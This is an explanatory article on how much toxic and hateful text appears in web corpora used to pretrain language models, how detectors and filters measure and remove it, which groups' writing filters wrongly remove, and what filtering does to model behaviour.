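# Toxic and Hateful Text in the Web Corpora Used to Train Language Models

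## How is toxic text in a training corpus measured, and how much is there?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human-written text, most of it from the web. The web contains racist abuse, pornography, threats and tips for self-starvation, and some of this material ends up in training corpora. Since about 2020, researchers have audited these corpora to find out how much of the text is toxic, where it comes from and how much of it remains after cleaning. Others have trained models on different amounts of toxic text to see what changes. Researchers disagree about whether developers should remove all of it. Any answer depends on how toxicity is measured, because "toxic" in this literature means whatever a particular tool or annotator labels as hateful, abusive, threatening, obscene or sexually explicit.

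Models encounter nearly all of this text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a huge body of text, the corpus, from the pieces before it. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or an angry rant in much the same way. Post-training, which then turns the base model into an assistant, uses far less text and shapes how the model behaves.

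### From the web to a corpus

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008 and adds a new release roughly every month. The raw pages vary widely in quality, so developers filter them. Researchers at Google made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) by cutting the April 2019 snapshot down to well-formed English and dropping every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms. FineWeb is a newer and much larger filtered corpus from the same archive.

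The makers of OpenWebText gathered about 8 million documents from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of 3 or more, copying the method behind WebText, the corpus on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The Pile mixes web pages with other kinds of writing. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 22 sources totaling 825 GiB, including a filtered portion of Common Crawl, an extended version of OpenWebText, books, biomedical papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron.

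### Three kinds of detector

Nobody can read billions of pages, so every audit relies on an automatic substitute for human judgement. The simplest is a blocklist of words, and a developer removes any document that contains one of them. Blocklists are fast and anyone can inspect them, but they ignore context, so they can remove a leaflet on sexual health because it shares many words with pornography.

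A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be judged toxic. Researchers in this field mostly use Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which gives each text a score from 0 to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its notion of toxicity comes from that setting, where a toxic comment is one rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Users of the classifier must still choose the score above which a text counts as toxic. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) notes that Jigsaw's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the purpose, so counts of toxic text can differ widely.

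In the newest method, a large language model uses a written rubric to assign each page to a category. A rubric can separate a page that promotes suicide from one about preventing it, which a single score cannot do, but this method takes far more computing per page.

### Pages that Reddit users linked to

Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective over both Reddit-based corpora and counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. By that measure, 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of GPT-2's training data are toxic. The GPT-2 figure is surprising because OpenAI had excluded a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities when it collected the pages. To check the tool, three of the researchers judged 100 OpenWebText documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them.

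Perspective also offers narrower labels, and the measured share depends about as much on the label as on the corpus. At the same 0.5 threshold, the share of OpenWebText that Perspective flags ranges from 1.4% for severe toxicity to 7.9% for flirtation, with identity attacks at 5.5%. For identity attacks, OpenWebText's share is even slightly higher than the 5.0% in GPT-2's data.

Toxic text is more common in pages from some sources than from others. Gehman and colleagues matched web addresses in OpenWebText with published ratings of news sites and found that less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of documents that scored as toxic (a correlation of −0.35). At least 212,000 documents, about 3% of the corpus, came from links posted in communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined, and these documents contained far more toxic text than the rest. They were included because the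 corpus used popularity on Reddit as a proxy for quality, and they were popular in those communities.

### Hate speech and sexual text in Common Crawl

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) measured hate speech in a sample more representative of the web than pages linked from Reddit. They took a random 1% of the files in the Common Crawl release of November and December 2020, filtered the pages by language, and ran three hate speech detectors on the remaining 5.8 million. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24% of pages. HateSonar, an older statistical classifier, flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%.

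The closeness of these numbers is misleading, because each detector found clear cases of hate speech that the others missed. The word list picked up racial slurs. HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and racial conspiracy theories, while many of DELIMIT's hits were pornographic pages describing violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's figure also depends on a rule of thumb, since Luccioni and Viviano counted a page only if it contained three or more listed terms. A threshold of one term would have given 17.8% of pages, and a threshold of ten would have given 1.2%. They measured sexual text only with a word list, which flagged 2.4%, 1.4% and 0.7% of pages at thresholds of one, three and ten terms.

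Luccioni and Viviano then tested a common cleaning method based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Developers often train a small model on Wikipedia and favour the web pages it predicts well, on the theory that these are better written. Luccioni and Viviano sorted their pages into thirds by perplexity. In the third with the lowest perplexity, the share of pages with three or more sexual terms fell from 1.36% to 0.42%. The share flagged as hate speech changed little, falling from 4.0% to 3.5% with HateSonar and rising from 5.2% to 5.8% with DELIMIT. A likely reason is that pornographic pages are often strings of keywords, whereas an essay on racial supremacy can be fluent.

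### Books and long documents

Gao and colleagues, who made the Pile, thought it better to document objectionable text than to eliminate it, because a general-purpose corpus will serve people with different needs. They ran a profanity detector over every component, but only to measure profanity, not to remove text. They found the Pile as a whole less profane than its Common Crawl portion, as were most of the other components individually. They limited the test to English after noticing that the detector flagged the German article "die" as profane. Longpre and colleagues report that the Pile's makers had already excluded some candidate sources as too toxic or explicit when choosing what to include.

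When Longpre and colleagues scored the Pile's components, books had substantially more profane, toxic and sexual content than the other domains, yet they also ranked near the top on a classifier that developers use to recognise well-written text. Novels contain swearing and sex in properly edited sentences. Gehman and colleagues had earlier found that 9.1% of 100,000 sentences sampled from the unpublished novels used to train GPT-1 scored as toxic. In both C4 and the Pile, highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than harmless ones, so a quality filter does not also serve as a toxicity filter.

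They were also longer, 2.5 times the average length in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile. Length makes the percentages in this literature harder to interpret because Jigsaw built Perspective for comments. A researcher who scores a whole book chapter must decide whether one toxic passage makes the whole chapter toxic.

That may partly explain a large discrepancy between two studies. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective with the same threshold of 0.5 as the audit of OpenWebText, and their filter removed 24% of C4 and 19% of the Pile. The earlier audit had found only 2.1% and 4.3% in its two corpora. Longpre and colleagues' copy of C4 had not gone through the obscene-word blocklist, which would raise its toxic share. If their percentages refer to volume of text, long toxic documents also weigh more than short harmless ones, but at 2.5 times the average length, 24% of the text would still be about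 10% of the documents. Differences in how the two teams scored long pages, or changes to Perspective between 2020 and 2023, could account for the rest. The share removed also depends heavily on the threshold. The same filter removed 2.3% of C4 at 0.95 and 39% at 0.3.

### Separating harm from talk about harm

Checking pages against a word list may give much the same result for a page that reports a lynching as for one that celebrates it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft tried to separate the two with a three-label rubric. "Toxic" pages promote or enact a harm, "topical" pages discuss it without promoting it, and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. For example, a guide to buying drugs on hidden markets is toxic, and a tutorial on ethical hacking is topical. The rubric covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (misinformation,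 conspiracy theories and radicalisation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to apply it to one million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The table gives the share of pages under each label. The columns do not add up exactly to the totals because one page can involve several harms.

| Kind of harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Toxic, FineWeb | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 | Topical, FineWeb |
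|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Any harm (total) | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

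C4 has about half the toxic share of raw Common Crawl, mostly because it has less sexual text (0.5% versus 2.2%), while its share of hate is no lower. This fits what perplexity filtering did to Common Crawl and suggests that the usual cleaning methods are mainly good at finding pornography. FineWeb's total toxic share is almost the same as Common Crawl's, but it has less sexual text and nearly twice the share of self-inflicted harm. Across the three corpora, extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts make up 91% of the toxic cases in the self-inflicted harm category.

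A filter can raise the share of racist essays in a corpus without letting in more of them, because removing many harmless shop listings raises the share of everything left. C4 and FineWeb contain relatively fewer shop pages than Common Crawl, which quality filters tend to discard, and relatively more news, health and law pages. This shift also helps to explain why the share of topical text doubles in C4 and triples in FineWeb.

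This audit and the 2021 one roughly agree on sexual text in Common Crawl but differ widely on hate. The three older detectors flagged between 4.0% and 6.4% of pages as hate, while the rubric labels 0.2% as toxic, or 1.4% with topical pages included. Much of the gap must come from definitions. A word list flags a news report that contains a slur, but the rubric does not label the report toxic on that basis alone. DELIMIT flagged violent pornography as hate, which can fall under the rubric's sexual category instead. The rubric also makes mistakes, and more of them on hate than on sexual text.

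### How errors change a percentage

To estimate those mistakes, Mendu and colleagues had two in-house specialists label 491 pages and compared the rubric's labels with theirs. Overall, the rubric had a precision (the fraction of flagged pages that are toxic) of 0.87 and a recall (the fraction of toxic pages that are flagged) of 0.79. On hate and violence, its precision and recall were lower, at 0.73 and 0.61, and the errors came largely from pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. Perspective scored 0.80 and 0.51 on the same pages. To use Perspective, the researchers split each page into 500-character pieces and applied a threshold of 0.4 to the highest score.

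These rates are enough to make two careful audits of the same corpus disagree. The number of pages that a tool catches correctly equals the number of toxic pages times recall, and it also equals the number of flagged pages times precision. Hence

flagged share = true share × recall ÷ precision.

Suppose that 4% of pages are truly toxic, or 40,000 in a million. The rubric catches 31,600 of them and flags about 36,300 pages in all, so an auditor using it would report 3.6%. Perspective catches 20,400 and flags 25,500 in all, so an auditor using it would report 2.6% for the same corpus. The estimate also depends on which model applies the rubric. With Google's Gemini 2 Flash in place of GPT-4 Omni, precision fell to 0.76 and recall to 0.55, which would give 2.9%. A smaller model derived from DeepSeek's R1 found only 3% of the toxic pages and would have given 0.24%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned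 the rubric's wording to GPT-4 Omni, so other models would be expected to do worse.

Both tools would be less precise on the open web than in this example. The specialists' 491 pages came mostly from a pool that an earlier, deliberately over-inclusive prompt had selected as possibly harmful, and up to a third of them were toxic. Toxic pages are much rarer on the open web, so a larger share of the flagged pages would be false alarms. If a third of the test pages were toxic, the rubric's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the others. At that rate, a million ordinary pages would produce more than 55,000 false alarms and 31,600 correct hits, so only about one flagged page in three would be toxic. This is a worst case, because many of the harmless test pages were hard ones, about suicide prevention or terrorism. The rubric flagged only 4.1% of Common Crawl altogether,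 so its false-alarm rate there cannot be much above 4%. Still, the published shares leave out missed toxic pages and include false alarms, and it is hard to know which error is larger without a hand-labelled random sample of ordinary pages.

The other limit is that most groups cannot afford to run GPT-4 Omni over trillions of words, so Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 pages labelled using the rubric. HarmFormer reproduces the toxic labels fairly well overall, with a recall of 0.81, but its recall for hate and violence is 0.44.

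### Searching a corpus, and corpora nobody outside can search

Both audits of Common Crawl used samples, and even a sample of a few million pages can miss a small but concentrated source. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) instead built a search engine, described in *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb*. They indexed about 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, covering the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text that a Swiss project had selected to train its own model, as well as an educational selection from FineWeb. Anyone with access can search for a phrase and get the matching passages and their web addresses, usually in a fraction of a second.

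The index does not show what share of the corpus is toxic. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched it for offensive terms from a published lexicon and got an average of about 7,600 hits per German phrase, but the search software by default stops counting at 10,000, so many of those totals are probably undercounts. Hits alone are also weak evidence of toxicity. A search for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" returned a joke encyclopaedia and a shop selling mugs. A search of the educational text for a slur against transgender people returned pages that use it, pages that argue against using it, and an investment firm with a similar name. The index is better suited to checking whether a given forum is in the corpus, or whether a passage that a model produced was copied from it.

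Outsiders cannot use these methods on a private corpus, and the makers of most prominent models keep theirs private. In 2023 Longpre and colleagues found that developers of many leading models either did not document how they curated their data or named their procedures without giving reasons or effects. They recorded a toxicity filter for four of the 17 well-known models they surveyed: Google's T5 and LaMDA, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and BLOOM, from an open research collaboration. An outsider who knows that a corpus was filtered still does not know how much toxic text remains. C4 and FineWeb are both filtered versions of Common Crawl, yet one has almost twice the share of toxic text as the other when measured by the same rubric.

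Partial access to a corpus can still reveal some of its sources. Gehman and colleagues had the text of GPT-2's corpus but not its web addresses, so they searched for near-duplicates in OpenWebText, whose addresses are public. They found at least 2.3 million documents in common and traced these back to Reddit. At least 63,000 came from banned or quarantined communities, including 40,000 from the quarantined forum r/The_Donald and 4,000 from the banned white-nationalist forum r/WhiteRights. When a corpus's text is also secret, outsiders can only draw inferences from similar public corpora. A developer who starts from Common Crawl starts with roughly 4% toxic pages by the Microsoft rubric, but only the developer would know what share remains after private filtering, and only if they measured it.

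## What do toxicity filters remove besides toxic text?

Outsiders can check what C4's toxicity filter removed because Google's researchers published their code and the blocklist. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without the blocklist and studied the difference. The list began as a way to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete and includes common words such as "sex" and "porn".

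### What the C4 blocklist removed

The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against 430 for the rest. Toxic documents tend to be long anyway, but removing a page for a single listed word also makes longer pages more likely to be removed. If every word of ordinary prose had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list, the blocklist would remove about 4% of 430-word pages and about 63% of 10,000-word book chapters.

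Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 of these documents and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Others consisted of hate speech, and a cluster on a harmless topic can still contain abusive pages, so the remaining 69% of documents can't be read as a false-alarm rate.

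They then looked at 22 patterns of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each one they calculated its pointwise mutual information with removal, which is the logarithm of

P(mention and removal) ÷ (P(mention) × P(removal)).

The result is zero if the word is unrelated to removal and positive if the two go together. The words with the highest values were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". Since "heterosexual" is among them, the cause is probably that any discussion of sexuality tends to include listed words. A page about same-sex marriage, for example, is likely to contain "sex".

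The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents and found that 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small. Even if they read 50 documents for each word, the true share for "gay" could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%. Most of the documents they read were offensive or sexual, so the blocklist was correct to remove them.

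### Whose English the blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues could not tell who had written each page, so they estimated its dialect with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. The model combines the words in the tweets with US census data on race and ethnicity to learn which words are typical of places with many Black, Hispanic or white residents. It gives any new text a probability for each of four categories, and the researchers assigned each page to the most probable one. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of those in the "other" category.

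The dialect model works badly on web pages, though. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied it to C4 and had three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, check a sample of the texts it picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The 42% therefore applies to pages whose vocabulary resembles that of tweets from Black neighbourhoods, including song lyrics and keyword spam as well as ordinary writing by Black authors.

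The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In Deas and colleagues' count, the blocklist reduced the number of such documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. They also ran a classifier that detects grammar instead of vocabulary, such as the habitual "be" in "he be driving", and found that the blocklist had lowered the frequency of all 17 constructions the classifier can recognise. This evidence is only partly independent, because the dialect model had selected the texts. The same problem affects their test of 16 newer language, quality and toxicity filters, 13 of which were more likely to remove African American texts than White-aligned ones. The texts chosen for that test had a dialect probability of at least 0.8, but the native speakers had recognised the dialect in fewer than a third of C4 texts in that range.

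### Bias in toxicity classifiers

Tweets, the kind of text Blodgett's team used to build the dialect model, provide better evidence about toxicity classifiers. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. All five classified tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. A difference in subject matter could explain part of that gap, but *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) reports that heavy use of African American expressions raises scores from Perspective and Detoxify, an open-source alternative, even when the subject is nearly the same.

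Some of the bias comes from the people who label the training examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this research and cites an experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. Another study in the review found that a toxicity scorer rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. In a third, four hate speech detectors correctly classified almost all harmless swearing but only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, probably because the training data contains many examples of friendly swearing and very few of friendly slurs.

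Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the vendor Tuteliq, argue that false alarms and missed harm both come from judging text by its vocabulary. A system that does this will flag a harmless sentence containing a slur but let through a polite request that a child keep a secret. Lowering its sensitivity to spare one dialect would also reduce protection for the people who speak it. They tested five open systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful sentences from similar harmless ones.

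Quality filters, rather than biased toxicity classifiers, may be the main reason that a group's language is rare in a corpus. *SLAyiNG* (2025) suggests that this may be true of queer slang in Dolma, an open training corpus. How well a model trained on Dolma predicted the slang terms correlated significantly with the terms' quality scores but not with their toxicity scores.

### What developers disclose, and which filters remove most

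Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) report in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters. They read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data. Some developers use only trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or start from pages that people have recommended, as the makers of OpenWebText did. Others discard pages that differ too much from a high-quality sample, score pages with a toxicity classifier, match them against word lists, or block whole websites. The last two strategies are to involve people in selecting or writing the data, and to filter according to an internal safety policy.

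Developers now disclose less about their data and filters. Those who built early models such as BERT published their data sources but did not consider harmful text. After critics drew attention to the problem around 2021, some developers released their filters and even unfiltered versions of their data. More recent reports give few details. The report on Google's Gemma mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and Stranisci and Hardmeier found no strategy for handling harmful text for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

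They then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 pages. In each sample, they matched about 128,000 mentions of people to Wikidata, a public database, and grouped the mentions by the person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

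| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
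| Quality filter, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklist and two of the classifiers removed clearly more mentions of women than of men, while Perspective removed both almost equally. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed. Other matches look like errors. The blocklist's most frequent match was "dick", and some of these were probably men called Dick, because every sentence in the test named a person. One of the most frequent matches from the Hatebase list was "married to".

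The gap between toxicity and quality filters arises partly because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences, but the quality filters to whole documents. C4's makers discarded a whole page if it contained one blocklisted word, so the blocklist had a larger effect than the table suggests. Even so, the quality filters are poor at removing toxic text. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged. The one modelled on OpenWebText kept 55% and 69.3%.

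### A 2026 audit of four filters

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested four filters on sentences that mention gender or national origin: the C4 blocklist, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. They conclude that these systems flag marginalised groups too often, miss explicit hate speech and remove much that people would keep.

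Among the filters, only the blocklist flagged sentences mentioning transgender people clearly more often than those mentioning cisgender people (76.8% against 48.5%). Hatebase (3.5% against 5.7%) and Dolma's classifier (20.5% against 23.0%) flagged transgender mentions slightly less often, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing in either group. All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often.

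These percentages are also hard to interpret. Stranisci and colleagues describe them as shares of the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If so, they measure how often each filter flagged sentences in that set, not how likely it is to flag a transgender mention in ordinary text. The four rates for each group should then add up to at least 100%, since every sentence has at least one flag, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. Either the description or some of the figures must be wrong.

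The evidence for missed hate speech is a set of 2,948 sentences, about 1% of the 257,210 without a flag. They passed all four filters, but one guardrail, MD-Judge, put them in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. Nobody checked most of them by hand, and when people reviewed a sample of what the guardrails had flagged, they wanted to keep 91.3% of it. Some hate speech surely passes these filters, but 2,948 is a poor estimate of how much.

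Two linguistics students on an internship reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had selected the sentences to include many on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so clear cases, which every system flags, were rarer than in ordinary filtered text. This inflates the share worth keeping. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.46. These two numbers imply that both students would have removed about 9% of the sentences, both would have kept about 76%, and they split on 15%. The published rates of around 90% probably count a split vote as a vote to keep.

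The students also had to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, so a vote to keep did not mean that the sentence was harmless. For example, they recommended keeping some advertisements for call girls so that sex workers would remain visible in the data. Most of what they saw still seems to have been worth keeping, but the 88.5% should not be used as a false-alarm rate for filters in general.

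The most extreme result is for sentences mentioning Central America or people from it. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of them, and two of the guardrails flagged 95.9% and 98.7%. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences, but a small sample doesn't explain the result. Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them, so there must be at least 400, because one flagged sentence in a smaller sample would round to 0.3% or more.

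A single word or a batch of repeated pages could explain the figure for Central Americans. The blocklist consists mainly of sexual terms, and the two filters that look for hateful language flagged almost none of these sentences. A few sexual websites repeating one advertisement that names a Central American nationality would produce this pattern. The paper gives no breakdown by word or website, and its error margins treat every sentence as independent, even when several come from one page. Without that breakdown, the figure is weak evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about Central Americans.

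### The case for filtering, and newer designs

Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists, but their objection doesn't apply to every kind of filter. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives the basic argument for filtering, which is that a model trained to predict toxic documents will learn to write like them. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) reports that the early word rules and perplexity filter used for Teuken, a European model, left room for improvement. The developers added a classifier for adult content for the last two trillion tokens. The paper reports that the classifier and instruction training together significantly reduced toxicity, but it doesn't separate their effects. The C4 blocklist also partly worked as intended. Deas and colleagues' native speakers found more inappropriate and stereotyping texts in the version without it, although they agreed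 very little on either question.

Newer filters are designed to remove fewer harmless pages, or at least to make mistakes visible. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for post-training data, uses Detoxify for the clear cases and can send the uncertain ones to a language model. In its example settings, it accepts texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. The language model can separate abuse from discussion of abuse, but it only checks texts that score between those thresholds, so a harmless text in African American English that scores 0.6 is rejected without this check.

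The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, rank pages with a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages. *Apertus* (2025) explains that they had few toxic examples to train on, so they counted any example with a toxicity score above zero as toxic. They then remove the highest-scoring 5% of pages in each language. This makes the loss predictable, but the cutoff doesn't depend on how much toxic text each language contains. Even with a perfect ranking, they would remove three harmless pages for every two toxic ones if 2% of the pages in a language were toxic, and would leave three-eighths of the toxic pages if 8% were. The developers also exempt collections of educational pages, assuming that the educational filter has already cleaned them. This is risky, given how much toxic text passed the quality filters in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test.

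GigaLekh, a Hindi corpus, instead uses a threshold based on content. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a large language model rate 320,000 documents for toxicity on a five-level scale, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and applied it to the whole corpus. They moved every document that scored 4 or 5 into a separate subset of 498,892 documents, which contains 0.6% of the documents but 1.7% of the tokens. They publish this subset alongside the main corpus for research on toxicity, so anyone can read the removed documents and count how many are harmless.

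## What does a model lose when toxic text is filtered out?

To measure the effect of filtering, researchers train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, then compare the two. Longpre and colleagues ran the largest public set of such comparisons, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on different versions of C4 and the Pile. The models whose training data contained less toxic text produced less of it, but they were also slightly worse at recognising it and at answering ordinary questions. It is less clear whether they did worse because they lacked toxic text in particular or because they had less text overall.

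### Three tests for each model

Longpre and colleagues used C4 without its blocklist and removed every document that scored above a Perspective threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They applied the original blocklist for comparison. On C4 they also tried an inverse toxicity filter, which removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06, and so increased the share of toxic text in what remained.

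To measure toxic generation, the researchers gave each base model the openings of web texts and had it write 25 continuations of each opening. They counted how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, separately for toxic and harmless openings. They also measured the share of toxic continuations for prompts that mention a gender, race or religion.

Toxicity identification was measured by fine-tuning each model (training it further on labelled examples of the task) separately on three datasets that define toxicity differently. Social Bias Frames covers offensive posts and the stereotypes they imply, DynaHate contains hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers, and ToxiGen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

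For question answering, they fine-tuned the models on one dataset, Natural Questions, and tested them on about 30, covering subjects from biomedicine to common sense.

### Results at each threshold

The table gives average changes relative to the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. "Data kept" probably refers to volume of text, because the blocklist removes 21% of C4 here, the same as the share of text removed in Dodge and colleagues' audit.

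| Filter | C4: data kept | C4: toxic generation | C4: identification | C4: question answering | Pile: data kept | Pile: toxic generation | Pile: identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% | – | – | – |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% | 99% | −1.9% | −0.5% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% | 97% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% | 91% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
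| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% | 81% | −26.7% | −1.6% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% | 60% | −31.1% | −2.7% |
| Blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – | 71% | −28.0% | −1.6% |

Longpre and colleagues describe a trade-off in which filtering makes a model worse at identifying toxic text but less likely to write it. The loss in identification was much smaller than the drop in toxic writing. Given 100 pairs of one toxic and one harmless text, the model trained on unfiltered C4 would rank about 89 correctly, compared with about 87 for the model trained on C4 filtered at a threshold of 0.5. The model trained on filtered data wrote toxic text about a third less often.

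At a threshold of 0.3, the number dropped to 84, mainly because of DynaHate. The score on the hardest DynaHate test set fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the ToxiGen score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The same threshold removed about as much of the Pile, but there the score on the hardest DynaHate set fell only from 84.1 to 81.3. The 5.2% loss on C4 may therefore be partly due to one unlucky training run.

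Training is expensive, so the researchers trained each model only once, and chance affects the scores. They report the scores of the unfiltered C4 model twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters. The two sets differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, and most of the changes in single test scores after toxicity filtering were smaller than that. But the averages over all four tests nearly agree, at 88.9 and 88.8, and identification gets worse with every stricter threshold on both corpora, so the direction of the effect is probably real. The differences between neighbouring thresholds mean little. The gain from the inverse filter comes from a single model, although it is about the same against either set of baseline scores (1.4% or 1.5%).

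Fine-tuning may also hide part of the loss. Before the identification test, each model was fine-tuned on 1.28 million labelled examples, counting repeats, so even the model with the most heavily filtered pretraining data had trained on plenty of toxic text. A model that only gets instructions in a prompt, as chatbots usually do, might show a larger gap. Longpre and colleagues did not test this, though they suspect the results would be similar.

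### Less toxic text, or just less text?

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that question answering may have declined because the model had less training data. One reason to doubt this is that other filters removed text and still raised scores. The inverse filter removed 8% of C4, and both toxicity identification and question answering improved. The strictest quality filter removed 54%, yet question answering rose by 0.7% and identification by 1.8%, slightly more than with the inverse filter.

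These comparisons are inconclusive. A quality filter discards advertisements and repetitive text, and removing those could help a model more than having less text hurts it. The inverse filter may help in a similar way if pages with the lowest toxicity scores tend to be formulaic.

Every model trained on about 185 billion tokens, over 88,064 steps with batches of 4,096 sequences of up to 512 tokens. Models with smaller corpora repeated more of their text. C4 without the blocklist has about 198 billion tokens, so a model given 61% of it would have processed each page about one and a half times. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeating a dataset up to four times did almost no harm compared with using new text. This suggests that any loss comes from reduced variety rather than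 reduced volume, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) also attributes it to reduced diversity.

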